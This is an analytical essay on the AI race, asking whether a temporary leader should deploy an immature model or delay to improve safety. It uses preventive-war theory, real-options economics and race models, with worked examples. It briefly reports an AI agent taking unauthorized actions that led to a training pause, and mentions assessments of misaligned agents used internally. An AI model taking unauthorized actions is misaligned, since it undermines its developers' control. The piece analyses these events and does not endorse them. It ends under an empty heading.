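# Would a temporary AI leader rush immature systems or wait for better ones?

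## What choice does a temporary leader face?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to tighten security and improve alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because the leading American developers tend to be within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months.

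A developer or state that is temporarily ahead can use the systems it already has, or it can use its lead to make them safer and more reliable while rivals try to catch up. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem, in which a state that expects to grow weaker than a neighbour must decide whether to fight while it is still strong. Military historians are familiar with another, in which commanders want a new weapon at the front before engineers have finished developing it. A leading AI company may face both problems at once.

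### A better system and a shorter lead

A temporary lead is an advantage in capability that its holder expects rivals to erase within months or a few years. The definition depends on the holder's expectation because a company that believes nobody can catch it has little reason to hurry, even if it is wrong. An immature system is a weapon or AI model that partly works but would be much safer, more reliable or more plentiful with more time.

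The longer a temporary leader spends fixing its system, the less time it has to profit from being ahead. For example, a hypothetical lab has a model that can do most of a programmer's work but sometimes deletes files it should leave alone, and its nearest competitor is eight months behind. Four months of repairs might make the deletions rare and would leave four months to profit from the lead. Eight months of repairs might make the model sound but use up the lead.

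The lab has some influence over both rates. If the engineers spend those four months making the model more capable without making it more careful, it will be as immature at the end as it was at the start. The lead shrinks faster if rivals can learn from a released product, and more slowly if the lab's own model speeds up its research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can do more than one further back to move the rest of the industry towards safer practices, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. This argument suits a company that wants to stay in front, but it could still be right. If it is, a leader that waits too long to deploy gives up influence as well as sales.

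### Ways of being immature

The word "immature" covers faults that have little in common, and they bear on timing differently.

A system may fail, as when a torpedo hits a ship and does not explode, or a model writes code that does not run. It may also work well but be scarce, as when an army has twenty of a new vehicle and needs five hundred, or an AI company has too few chips to serve everyone who wants to use its model. Waiting is a fairly reliable way to fix a shortage, because it is easier to forecast a factory's output than to forecast when someone will find the cause of a fault.

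Using a system can also expose it to rivals. The first use shows them that such a system is possible, and often much about how it works. Stephen Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of MIT lecture notes, observes that states hide their capabilities to keep the advantage of surprise. A leader that uses a secret weapon early and in small numbers gives up that surprise for a small result. With AI, the exposure can go further. Rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, a practice known as distillation, or steal its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Better security helps against theft, but waiting can't remove the exposure entirely, because using a finished system also reveals something about it.

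Finally, a system may harm its user, as gas does when the wind blows it back over the trench it came from. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can do things that nobody told it to do. Anthropic paused some of its training because of this problem, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses the same worry. In it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

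A weapon may still be better than none even if it fails half the time or only twenty exist, so a leader under pressure can have sound reasons to use it. But a system that turns against its owner may leave the owner worse off than having no system, so a shrinking lead is a much weaker reason to rush, provided the owner knows about the danger.

### Three kinds of deployment

A leader can deploy a system by releasing it to the public, using it internally or using it against a rival. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. For an AI company, that includes using a model to do AI research.

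A leader can make different choices about when to release a system publicly, use it internally and use it against a rival. Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding ways into computer systems, is an example. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that the jump in capabilities was too large for general release, and gave the model to a limited group of partners for cyber defence. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the model was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A government with such a model could have used it against another country's networks, and would have had reason to do so early, before defenders with similar tools found and repaired the weak points.

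So one model can imply, for different reasons, that a leader should be cautious in public, use its systems early at home and, if it is a state with hostile intentions, attack quickly.

Public release brings in revenue and users but exposes the model to misuse and distillation. A developer can also give different users different levels of access. Anthropic later released a single new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

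Internal use exposes much less to competitors, and it may lengthen the lead. According to ABC News, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. A leader that fears being overtaken therefore has a strong reason to start internal use early. Anthropic has set itself a separate rule for internal use and will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

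An early start inside the company is not always a rush, though. Delaney and colleagues describe the weeks or months before a release as a time of safety testing, evaluation and iteration, which help a model mature. The early start could be called a rush if the company gives the model real responsibilities, such as writing its successor's code, before running the tests that should come first.

Use against a rival has the thinnest public record of the three. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match or exceed human abilities) could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others. A state acting on that temptation might deploy an AI model to break into a rival's data centre. It might instead bomb the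 data centre with ordinary missiles, which would not count as deploying AI, though the same fear of losing a lead may motivate both attacks.

### Windows, preventive war and pre-emptive war

A window of opportunity is a period in which an actor can achieve something it expects to be unable to achieve later. A lead creates such a window only if it lets the leader do something it could not do on equal terms with its rivals. A company that is six months ahead, for example, may find that six months is too short to win any customer it would not have won anyway.

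Going to war because such a window is closing is usually called preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines it as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. A state following this "better now than later" logic may attack a rival that isn't planning any attack, because it expects the rival to be stronger in a few years. Levy cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a limited strike with this motive.

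In a pre-emptive war, one side attacks because it believes war is coming within days or weeks and wants the advantage of striking first. Van Evera gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example. Levy distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive war by what leaders want. Leaders who pre-empt would prefer no war but think they have no choice, while those who act preventively want a war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

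Van Evera points out that if striking first brings an advantage, both sides have it, so each has a reason to forestall the other. A shift in power gives only the declining side a reason to fight early, since the rising side would rather wait. A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other. For example, reliable warning of an attack calms two states that each fear a surprise, but it doesn't reassure a state that fears how strong its neighbour will be in five years.

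AI companies' releases can follow either pattern. A company is pre-empting if it brings forward a launch because it has heard that a competitor will announce a similar model on Thursday. Its reasoning is preventive if it launches an unfinished model because it expects to be behind by next summer. An agreement on launch dates might help in the first case but would do much less in the second.

In both cases leaders act on what they believe about the future. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* traces the preventive motive to leaders' perceptions of decline and their fear of its consequences. Van Evera judges that real windows are rare but leaders often perceive them, so a leader can rush to use one that doesn't exist.

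### Why weapons are the usual comparison

Writers on the AI race compare AI to weapons partly because advanced AI, like some earlier weapons, might change which states are strong. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the competition between the United States and China this way, and its contributors consider whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance. Weapons are also a practical comparison because many of the cases are over. Historians can read what the decision-makers wrote at the time and see how the weapons performed, whereas AI companies make most of their decisions about unfinished models in private.

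The main limit of the comparison is that a company has less to lose by waiting than a state at war. An army waiting for a better weapon may lose soldiers every day to an enemy who is trying to destroy it, while a company that waits loses some customers, and perhaps some staff, to competitors who want its market. In the short run, it may not lose even that much. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, though the announcement may not have caused the rise.

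That makes the pressure to rush look weaker for a company than for an army. But a company also has less reason to wait when the harm would fall on others. If a new weapon blows up in its crew's hands, the army that rushed it suffers the harm. If a company releases a model that criminals can use, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. A company's motives can also resemble a state's. One of Amodei's reasons for not stopping AI development altogether is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is closer to a military argument than a commercial one.

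### What would count as rushing or waiting

A leader rushes when, because its lead is shrinking, it deploys a system that it knows falls short of its own standard. The best evidence is a record showing that people who asked for more time lost the argument to people who said there was none. Without such a record, it helps to look for changes in behaviour as rivals get closer, such as shorter tests or a lower safety threshold. Early deployment alone proves little, because the leader may have thought the system was ready, or may have been losing badly and had nothing else to try. Motives are also usually mixed. Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive was sufficient to cause, and prefers to treat it as one cause among several.

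A leader waits when it has a usable system, believes that rivals are closing in, and still holds back to improve the system. A delay alone is also weak evidence of this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the key passage of Amodei's essay. One reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway.

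A leader can help settle such doubts by visibly diverting resources from capabilities work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment. A company keeping to its ordinary schedule would have little reason to do that. Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by January. Tying the restart to a result is a stronger promise than only naming a date, but it is still weak if the company alone decides whether it has met the condition.

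It also matters which step the leader delays. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the November announcement as a pause in general release, while Rojas describes a delay to pretraining that leaves the current models available. A company could stop training and keep selling its current models, or it could keep training and withhold a finished model from the public while its own researchers use it.

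Evidence is hardest to collect on leaders that saw their advantage fading and did nothing. Levy stresses that states do not always respond to a coming decline with war. A list of only early attacks and half-finished weapons would leave out the leaders that did nothing and make rushing look more common than it is.

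## When does waiting pay while a rival is catching up?

Even a company with no rivals can have a good reason to hold back a product that would make money today. Economists call this reason the option value of waiting, which is what someone gains by delaying an irreversible step until they know more or the system is better. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, treat a chance to invest as something like a financial option, which its holder can use now or keep for later. Waiting gives the holder better information, though never complete information.

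Pindyck (1990) had already explained the idea in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, using an imaginary widget factory. The factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds now gets a factory with an expected value of $1,100, for an expected gain of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain is $386 in present value.

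So waiting is worth $86, even though the firm loses a year's sales and the average price next year is the same as today's. The benefit comes from the case where the price falls. A firm that waited still has its $800, while one that built immediately has a factory worth $550.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm can't get its money back after building and can still build later. Even then, Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would matter more than the protection against a fall in price. But the benefit of waiting can be large. According to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), it can be optimal to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

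A lone AI developer with an immature model has the same reason to wait, because testing may show that the model is worse than it looked, and the developer can then decide not to release it. It also has a second reason, because its engineers can repair the model in the meantime, whereas the factory doesn't improve during the year.

### Adding a rival

Pindyck mentions that a firm can't wait long when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. Suppose we add to his factory example a rival that may build first during the year, leaving the firm that waited with nothing. A 22% chance of this is enough to cancel the whole benefit of waiting, since 78% of the $386 that waiting is worth without a rival is about $300, the value of building now.

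That calculation leaves out the fact that a real rival chooses its own date, knowing that the leader is choosing one too. Including those choices makes it a pre-emption game, a model of timing in which each player gains by acting just before the other.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analyse the best-known version of this problem in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Two firms can adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and whichever adopts first earns extra profits until the other follows. Suppose a firm with no rival would do best to adopt in December. If one firm plans on December, the other does better by adopting in November and taking the extra profits. The first firm can foresee this and would rather adopt in October, and so on back through the year. Each step makes adoption more expensive. The process stops at the date when the higher price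 of adopting early cancels out the whole advantage of being first, so going first is worth exactly as much as going second.

Fudenberg and Tirole prove this for two firms and show that it does not generally hold for larger groups. They also find an exception when the gain from pre-empting is small enough, in which case both firms can adopt late and be better off.

The two firms in this model start level, whereas a temporary leader starts ahead. Nobody can pre-empt the leader until its rival has something to deploy, so it can wait until shortly before then and keep part of the gain from waiting. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, show that under some conditions a firm with a tiny head start can pre-empt its rivals altogether, ending the race. Whether this happens depends on whether a firm that is behind can leap past the leader.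 A temporary leader expects to be caught, so it can't count on its rivals to give up.

### When uncertainty makes both sides wait

Competition doesn't always speed up research. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) studies two firms that could each start research towards the same patent. Starting is irreversible, only the first firm to make the discovery gets the patent, and the patent's value changes unpredictably. Once a firm starts, it has a constant chance of making the discovery in any given period. Starting first is therefore an advantage but doesn't guarantee a win, because the other firm can start later and still make the discovery first.

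Weeds finds two patterns. In the first, one firm starts early, the other follows later, and both end up with equal and rather low payoffs. In the second, both wait longer than a single firm without competitors would. Once one firm starts, its rival has less to gain from holding back and so starts sooner than it otherwise would. Each firm foresees this and prefers to wait. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone breaks away near the end and everybody sprints.

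Joint waiting becomes more likely as the value of the prize gets more volatile, and less likely as the chance of a quick discovery rises. Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort get a similar result in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999), which adds uncertainty to Fudenberg and Tirole's model. In one of their scenarios, firms pre-empt each other when uncertainty is low, but when it is high, both do best by investing together later. They also show that a firm afraid of being pre-empted may rationally invest in a project it expects to lose money.

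This kind of patience is fragile. Wherever Weeds finds that both firms could wait, she finds that they could also rush, with one starting only because it fears the other will. Both would be better off waiting, but neither can ensure that alone. Patience also depends on each firm seeing the other start. If an AI company starts using a new model internally, its rivals may not react, because nobody outside the company knows.

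In these models, what firms invest in stays the same while they wait. Huisman and Kort's *Strategic Technology Adoption Taking into Account Future Technological Improvements* comes closer to the choice between an immature system and a better one. Two firms can adopt today's technology or wait for an improved version that will arrive at an unknown time. If the improved version is unlikely to arrive soon, both firms ignore it and compete to adopt first, as in the usual pre-emption game. If it is somewhat likelier to arrive soon, they still compete to adopt first, but the loser waits for the new version. If it is likelier still, the second firm to adopt does better than the first, so the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm wants the other to go first. If the new version is very likely to arrive soon, both wait for it.

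So rushing makes most sense for a leader when a better system is far off, but the follower's prospects also matter. In *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003), Huisman and Kort again find outcomes ranging from pre-emption to an advantage for whoever goes second. A company may have little reason to be first if rivals can copy what it has shown to be possible and avoid its mistakes.

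### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate of any real system. A leader has a system that it can deploy once. Let

- p be the chance that the system works safely,
- V the gain if it does,
- D the loss if it does not,
- h the monthly chance that the rival deploys first,
- F the leader's payoff if that happens, and
- p′ the amount by which p rises in a month of further work.

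If the leader deploys now, it can expect pV − (1 − p)D. If it works on the system for another month, p goes up by p′. Each bit of added probability replaces a loss of D with a gain of V, so the month's work is worth p′(V + D). But there is a chance h that the rival goes first during the month, in which case the leader gets F instead of what it could have had today. Waiting therefore pays while

p′(V + D) > h[pV − (1 − p)D − F].

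Suppose p is 0.80 and rises by 0.02 a month, V is 100, D is 200, h is 0.1 and F is 0. Deploying now is worth 80 − 40 = 40. Another month of work adds 0.02 × 300 = 6, and the risk of being beaten subtracts 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the leader waits.

The leader eventually deploys, because the better its system gets, the more it would lose if the rival went first. The value of deploying grows by 6 a month. When it reaches 60, the expected loss from the rival going first is also 6 a month, so the leader should deploy. This happens after about 3.3 months, when p is about 0.87.

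The plan to wait those 3.3 months is worth only about 43 to the leader, against 40 for deploying at once. Waiting cuts the chance that the leader's own deployment ends badly from 20% to about 13%, but the 28% chance that the rival deploys during that time offsets most of the benefit to the leader.

If the rival is somewhat faster, with h at 0.2, the risk of being beaten reduces the expected value of waiting by 8 a month, and the leader deploys at once with a one in five chance of failure. The same happens if h stays at 0.1 but being beaten is a disaster in its own right, with F at −40. Under enough pressure, a leader will even deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good, as in Huisman and Kort's model. With p at 0.65, deploying is worth −5, but if F is −40 and h is 0.2, each month of waiting loses 7 through the risk of being beaten and gains only 6, so the leader deploys.

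The example assumes that a one-day lead is worth as much as a one-year lead. If V fell by 2.5 a month as the lead shrank, waiting would reduce the leader's payoff by another 2 a month, and the leader would have no reason to wait.

The example also leaves out what testing can reveal. Suppose the leader could run a one-month test and learn for certain whether its system is one of the bad ones. It would then deploy only a good system, and if the rival stood still, its expected payoff would double from 40 to 80 without any repairs. Even with the faster rival, the test would be well worth a month's delay. This is the same option value as in Pindyck's factory example, and it suggests that a leader short of time should prioritize finding out whether its system is safe over making small improvements to it.

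### Evidence from races between scientists

Scientists who fear that another team will publish first face much the same choice. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models how long researchers let an idea mature when they can't see whether anyone else has had it. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) builds on that model and tests it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures. The archive suits this test unusually well because it scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, regardless of how interesting the protein is.

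Hill and Stein compared proteins that looked very promising beforehand with proteins that looked unpromising. Scientists finished their work on the promising ones more than two months faster, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the archive and who cared less about publishing first, which suggests that any greater difficulty of working on promising proteins is not the whole explanation. In a survey experiment, researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they believed a project was competitive.

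In the model, more valuable projects are more rushed because they attract more competitors, which corresponds to a higher h. A large gap between the rewards for first and second place also shortens the work. If the same holds for AI, leaders will be more tempted to rush important systems than minor ones.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a poor protein structure rarely hurts anyone, and another team can replace it. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, though Hill and Stein estimate that the improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. When D is close to zero, as it is here, the inequality above also predicts a rush. The study is good evidence that competition makes careful people hurry when mistakes do little harm, but it doesn't show what they would do if mistakes were dangerous.

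### If the leader knows when the rival will arrive

With h at 0.1, the rival takes ten months to arrive on average, but it could arrive next week. A leader that knew the arrival date could keep working on its system until just before then, as long as the system was still getting safer. If the rival were due in exactly six months, p would reach 0.92 and deployment would be worth 76.

In the example, knowing when the rival will deploy is surprisingly valuable. A leader that knows the rival will deploy in exactly 15 days can work for those 15 days and then expect a payoff of 43. A leader that doesn't know the date expects the same payoff, even though its rival will take ten months on average. It can't use most of those ten months because it has to protect itself against an early arrival.

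The leader doesn't need an exact date to benefit. If it were sure only that the rival was at least three months away, it could work for three months without risk and raise the value of deploying to 58. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a similar point about verification, meaning measures such as independent safety audits and monitoring of computing hardware. If a leader can confirm that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, it can act for that period as though it had no competitor.

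But Tan also expects a rush at the end of the waiting period. A lagging side that learns its opponent is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Knowing when the rival will be ready is therefore useful only if the rival can't bring that date forward. The date is fairly reliable if it depends on the completion of a data centre, but not if it depends on the rival's own safety tests, which the rival can cut short. It will have a reason to do so if it finds out that the leader plans to deploy the day before.

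AI companies seldom have such knowledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal capabilities become visible to others only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond. A leader can therefore infer little from its rival's public products about how close the rival is. Learning late is also harmful in models where a disaster would hit both sides. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that a race goes further if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped.

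### Which inputs are hardest to know

A small error in any one input can lead the leader to make the wrong choice. The table shows how much each input can change, with the others held fixed, before the leader in the example should deploy immediately.

| Input | Value in the example | Deploy at once if it is |
|---|---|---|
| h, monthly chance that the rival goes first | 0.10 | above 0.15 |
| p′, monthly rise in the chance of success | 0.020 | below 0.013 |
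| V, gain from success | 100 | above 133 |
| D, loss from failure | 200 | below 150 |
| F, payoff if the rival goes first | 0 | below −20 |

The rate of improvement, p′, is probably the hardest to know. Tan says that neither the chance of success nor the size of the disaster can be observed in practice. A developer that can't measure p well will be even worse at measuring how much it changes in a month, especially since its tests may miss the most dangerous faults. The rate also falls if engineers spend the time on capabilities instead.

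The leader can gather evidence about h from hiring, chip purchases and the rival's past releases. But rivals hide what they can, and underestimating h can do more harm than overestimating it. If the leader believes h is 0.1 and waits 3.3 months, but h is really 0.2, its plan is worth about 31. Deploying at once would have been worth 40, so it loses about 9. If it deploys at once because it believes h is 0.2, but h is really 0.1, it loses only about 3. On these numbers, a leader that is unsure about its rival should lean towards rushing, which may help explain why a vague fear of competitors can push a leader to rush as strongly as a well-founded one.

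F depends on how much is left for whoever comes second. Tan sets F near zero for artificial general intelligence, on the view that the first to build it will dominate everyone else. Hill and Stein let the second team keep part of the credit. Most AI products so far look closer to the second case, since several companies sell similar models to overlapping customers. But a company or government that expects the winner to take everything will still act on that belief.

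D depends partly on whose losses the leader counts. If half of the 200 falls on outsiders and the leader ignores that half, D is 100. A month's work is then worth 4, less than the 6 the leader expects to lose by waiting, so it deploys at once. Someone who counted everyone's losses but agreed with the leader on every other number would wait.

### If deployment can be staged or reversed

The example so far assumes that the leader makes one irreversible decision. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* reports the view, which it traces to Dixit and Pindyck, that the usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs suits only reversible investments. A developer loses less from a failed system if it can withdraw the system quickly. If withdrawal cut D from 200 to 100, the leader in the example would deploy at once. Early deployment would be reasonable this time because the harm would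 really be smaller.

A company can only partly reverse the deployment of an AI model. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recover stolen weights or take back outputs that a rival has already used for distillation. A state also can't undo an attack on another country that it carried out with a model.

The developer can also learn things from deployment that it would never learn in the laboratory. If real use is the only way to find the remaining faults, p doesn't rise while the system sits unused, and waiting has a downside but no benefit. This is the best argument for releasing an immature system early, and it is strongest for faults that are frequent and mild. A fault that appears once in a million uses may take a million uses to find, but if it is catastrophic, the harm from finding it that way would be too great.

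A staged release provides some of the learning with less of the risk. Suppose a trial with a few trusted partners doubles the rate of improvement, so that p rises by 0.04 a month, and does negligible harm. A month's delay to the full release is now worth 12. Even with the faster rival, where the expected loss from waiting is 8, the leader should delay the full release for a little under two months, whereas without the trial it would have released immediately. Anthropic staged its release of Claude Mythos Preview by limiting access at first, though it did not give pressure from a rival as its reason.

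The rival may learn from a release too. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) studies two firms that are unsure whether a project is profitable. The first to invest gains market share, but its investment also gives the other firm information. The firms try to pre-empt each other if the market share matters more, and each waits for the other to go first if the information matters more. A leader can shift that balance in its favour by choosing a form of deployment from which it learns more than its rivals do, such as internal use or a trial with partners who agree to keep the results private.

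## Does the risk of a shared disaster make a leader wait?

In the worked example above, the leader lost 200 if its own system failed but nothing if its rival deployed first. Some of the disasters that AI researchers worry about, however, would harm everyone. If a company lost control of a very capable AI system, competitors that had waited could suffer as much as that company.

In some models of AI races, a leader is more careful when a mistake could ruin everyone, itself included. In others, the size of the disaster makes no difference, or even gives the leader a reason to hurry. The results differ mostly because the models have different assumptions about what will happen if the leader holds back.

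### How a lead turns into safety

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

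Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the front team leads by Δ. If the front team chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking would give the second team a payoff of just under s − Δ, while letting the front team win would give it (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as es is no more than Δ, so the front team can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At that level, with a lead of 0.3, the front team's AI has a 30% chance of working if e is 1 and a 60% chance if e is 0.5.

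The front team uses its whole lead for safety and goes no further. Payoffs are scaled from 0 for disaster to 1 for victory, so e also falls if the disaster gets worse while the prize stays the same. In this model, a worse disaster makes the race safer, because the second team can win only by making the disaster more likely, and it is less willing to do that when the disaster would be worse.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with capabilities between 0 and 2 and e set to 1.

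| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, so the leader has less room to slow down without being overtaken. Knowing where each team stands is harmful because it gives a team with a rival just behind a clear reason to cut corners. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race.

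This seems to contradict the previous section, in which a leader could wait longer if it knew when its rival would arrive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) helps explain the difference. It adds luck to the model, so the higher score usually wins but not always. States that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and cut corners. If a tiny lead settles the race, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of relaxing, and it is safer for each state to know only its own capability. If luck plays a larger part, it is safer for both to know each other's capabilities.

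One of the paper's examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a false belief about a rival can drive a race, but it fits the model only loosely, because the evidence is about how many missiles the Americans built and includes little about how safe they were.

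Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the eventual loser, and not just the winner, can cause the disaster. Each state's caution then protects it less, so each is less cautious.

### When the disaster drops out of the decision

Tan takes this problem to its extreme by assuming that the risk is the same whoever deploys. Two racers can each deploy an AI that is worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deploying costs I, and the AI works safely with probability p. If it fails, both racers lose D. If it works, the follower gets nothing. The expected payoffs are

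leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: −(1 − p)D.

A racer would rather lead than follow if pV > I. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in the leader's and the follower's payoffs, so it cancels when the two are compared.

If p is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100, a racer prefers leading to following when V is above 10/0.8 = 12.5. But the leader's payoff is positive only if V is above (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5. Between those two values, both racers want to deploy first even though whoever does so expects a negative payoff. If V is 20, for example, the leader expects −14 and the follower expects −20.

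Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D rises from 100 to 1,000, a racer still deploys above 12.5, but deployment is worth its risk only above 262.5. In this model, a worse disaster therefore widens the range in which racers deploy at an expected loss, without making any of them wait.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to hold. So the worse a nuclear war would be, the stronger the reason not to start one. In Tan's AI race, holding back doesn't reduce the risk, because the rival goes ahead with an equally dangerous system.

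For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller AI accident would serve as a warning and slow the race. If an accident convinced both racers that p was only 0.6, the value of V above which they would deploy would rise only a little, from 12.5 to 16.7. The value at which deployment was worth its risk would rise much more, from 37.5 to 83.3.

### A leader who thinks it is the safer one

Suppose the leader still gives its own system a 0.8 chance of working safely but gives its rival's only 0.7. If the rival deploys, the leader now expects to lose 30. If the leader deploys, it expects 0.8V − 20 − 10, or 0.8V − 30. Leading is better than following for any V above zero, so the threshold falls from 12.5 to zero.

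The difference in safety gives the leader an extra incentive to deploy, equal to D times the gap between the two probabilities, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Here it is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which exactly covers the cost of deploying. With D at 200, the leader would deploy even a system that lost it money when it worked. So D matters again, but now a worse disaster makes the leader hurry. The people most worried about an AI disaster may therefore rush the most, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors.

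Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI. All three have presented their work partly as a way to keep powerful AI from being shaped by people they trust less. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company racing for profit would also have reason to make them.

The argument can be sound. If the rival really is at 0.7 and about to deploy, going first cuts the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%. But the argument depends heavily on comparing the safety of the two systems, which the leader is badly placed to do because it knows its own precautions in detail and its rival's mostly from outside. If the two systems are equally safe, the threshold should be 12.5, and if the rival's is better, at 0.9, it should be 25. When two racers each believe they are the safer one, both hurry, even though at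 least one of them is wrong.

### What Tan's result depends on

The disaster cancels out completely only if the rival is certain to deploy when the leader doesn't. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r when the leader doesn't, and that if neither deploys, both get zero. With equally safe systems, the leader should deploy only if V is above (30 − 20r)/0.8. This threshold is 12.5 when r is 1, as before, and 25 when r is 0.5. When r is 0 it is 37.5, the value at which deployment is worth its risk. A leader therefore needs to know both how dangerous the system is and how likely its rival is to deploy. Tan argues that the cancellation also holds with more than two racers. Extra racers probably strengthen it, since they make it more likely that somebody will deploy.

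Tan also compares leading with following at a single moment. Safety improves with time in the model, but the threshold takes p as it stands when the racers decide. The previous section's example allows for a further month of work, which raises p by p′ while the rival has a chance h of deploying first. Let q be the chance that the rival's system works safely. If a failure by either side costs both of them D, waiting pays while

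p′(V + D) > h[pV − I + (p − q)D].

If the two systems are equally safe, D drops out of the right-hand side, as Tan says it should, but it stays on the left because a month's work makes the disaster less likely. With p′ at 0.02 and h at 0.1, as before, and Tan's other numbers as above, the leader waits if V is below 50. If D doubles to 200, the leader waits if V is below about 83, so a worse shared disaster makes this leader more willing to wait.

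The risk of a shared disaster no longer encourages a leader to wait if it thinks its rival's system is much less safe than its own. A larger D favours waiting only while p′, the rate at which the leader's system is getting safer, is greater than h(p − q), the rate at which the rival might deploy multiplied by the safety gap between the two systems. With these numbers, the gap must be less than 0.2. A leader that rates its own safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75 becomes more patient as D rises, while one that rates its rival's at 0.5 becomes less patient.

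Finally, Tan assumes that the winner takes everything, which isn't the case in today's market for AI models. If the follower received a quarter of V, racers would deploy above 25 instead of 12.5.

### When holding back can prevent the disaster

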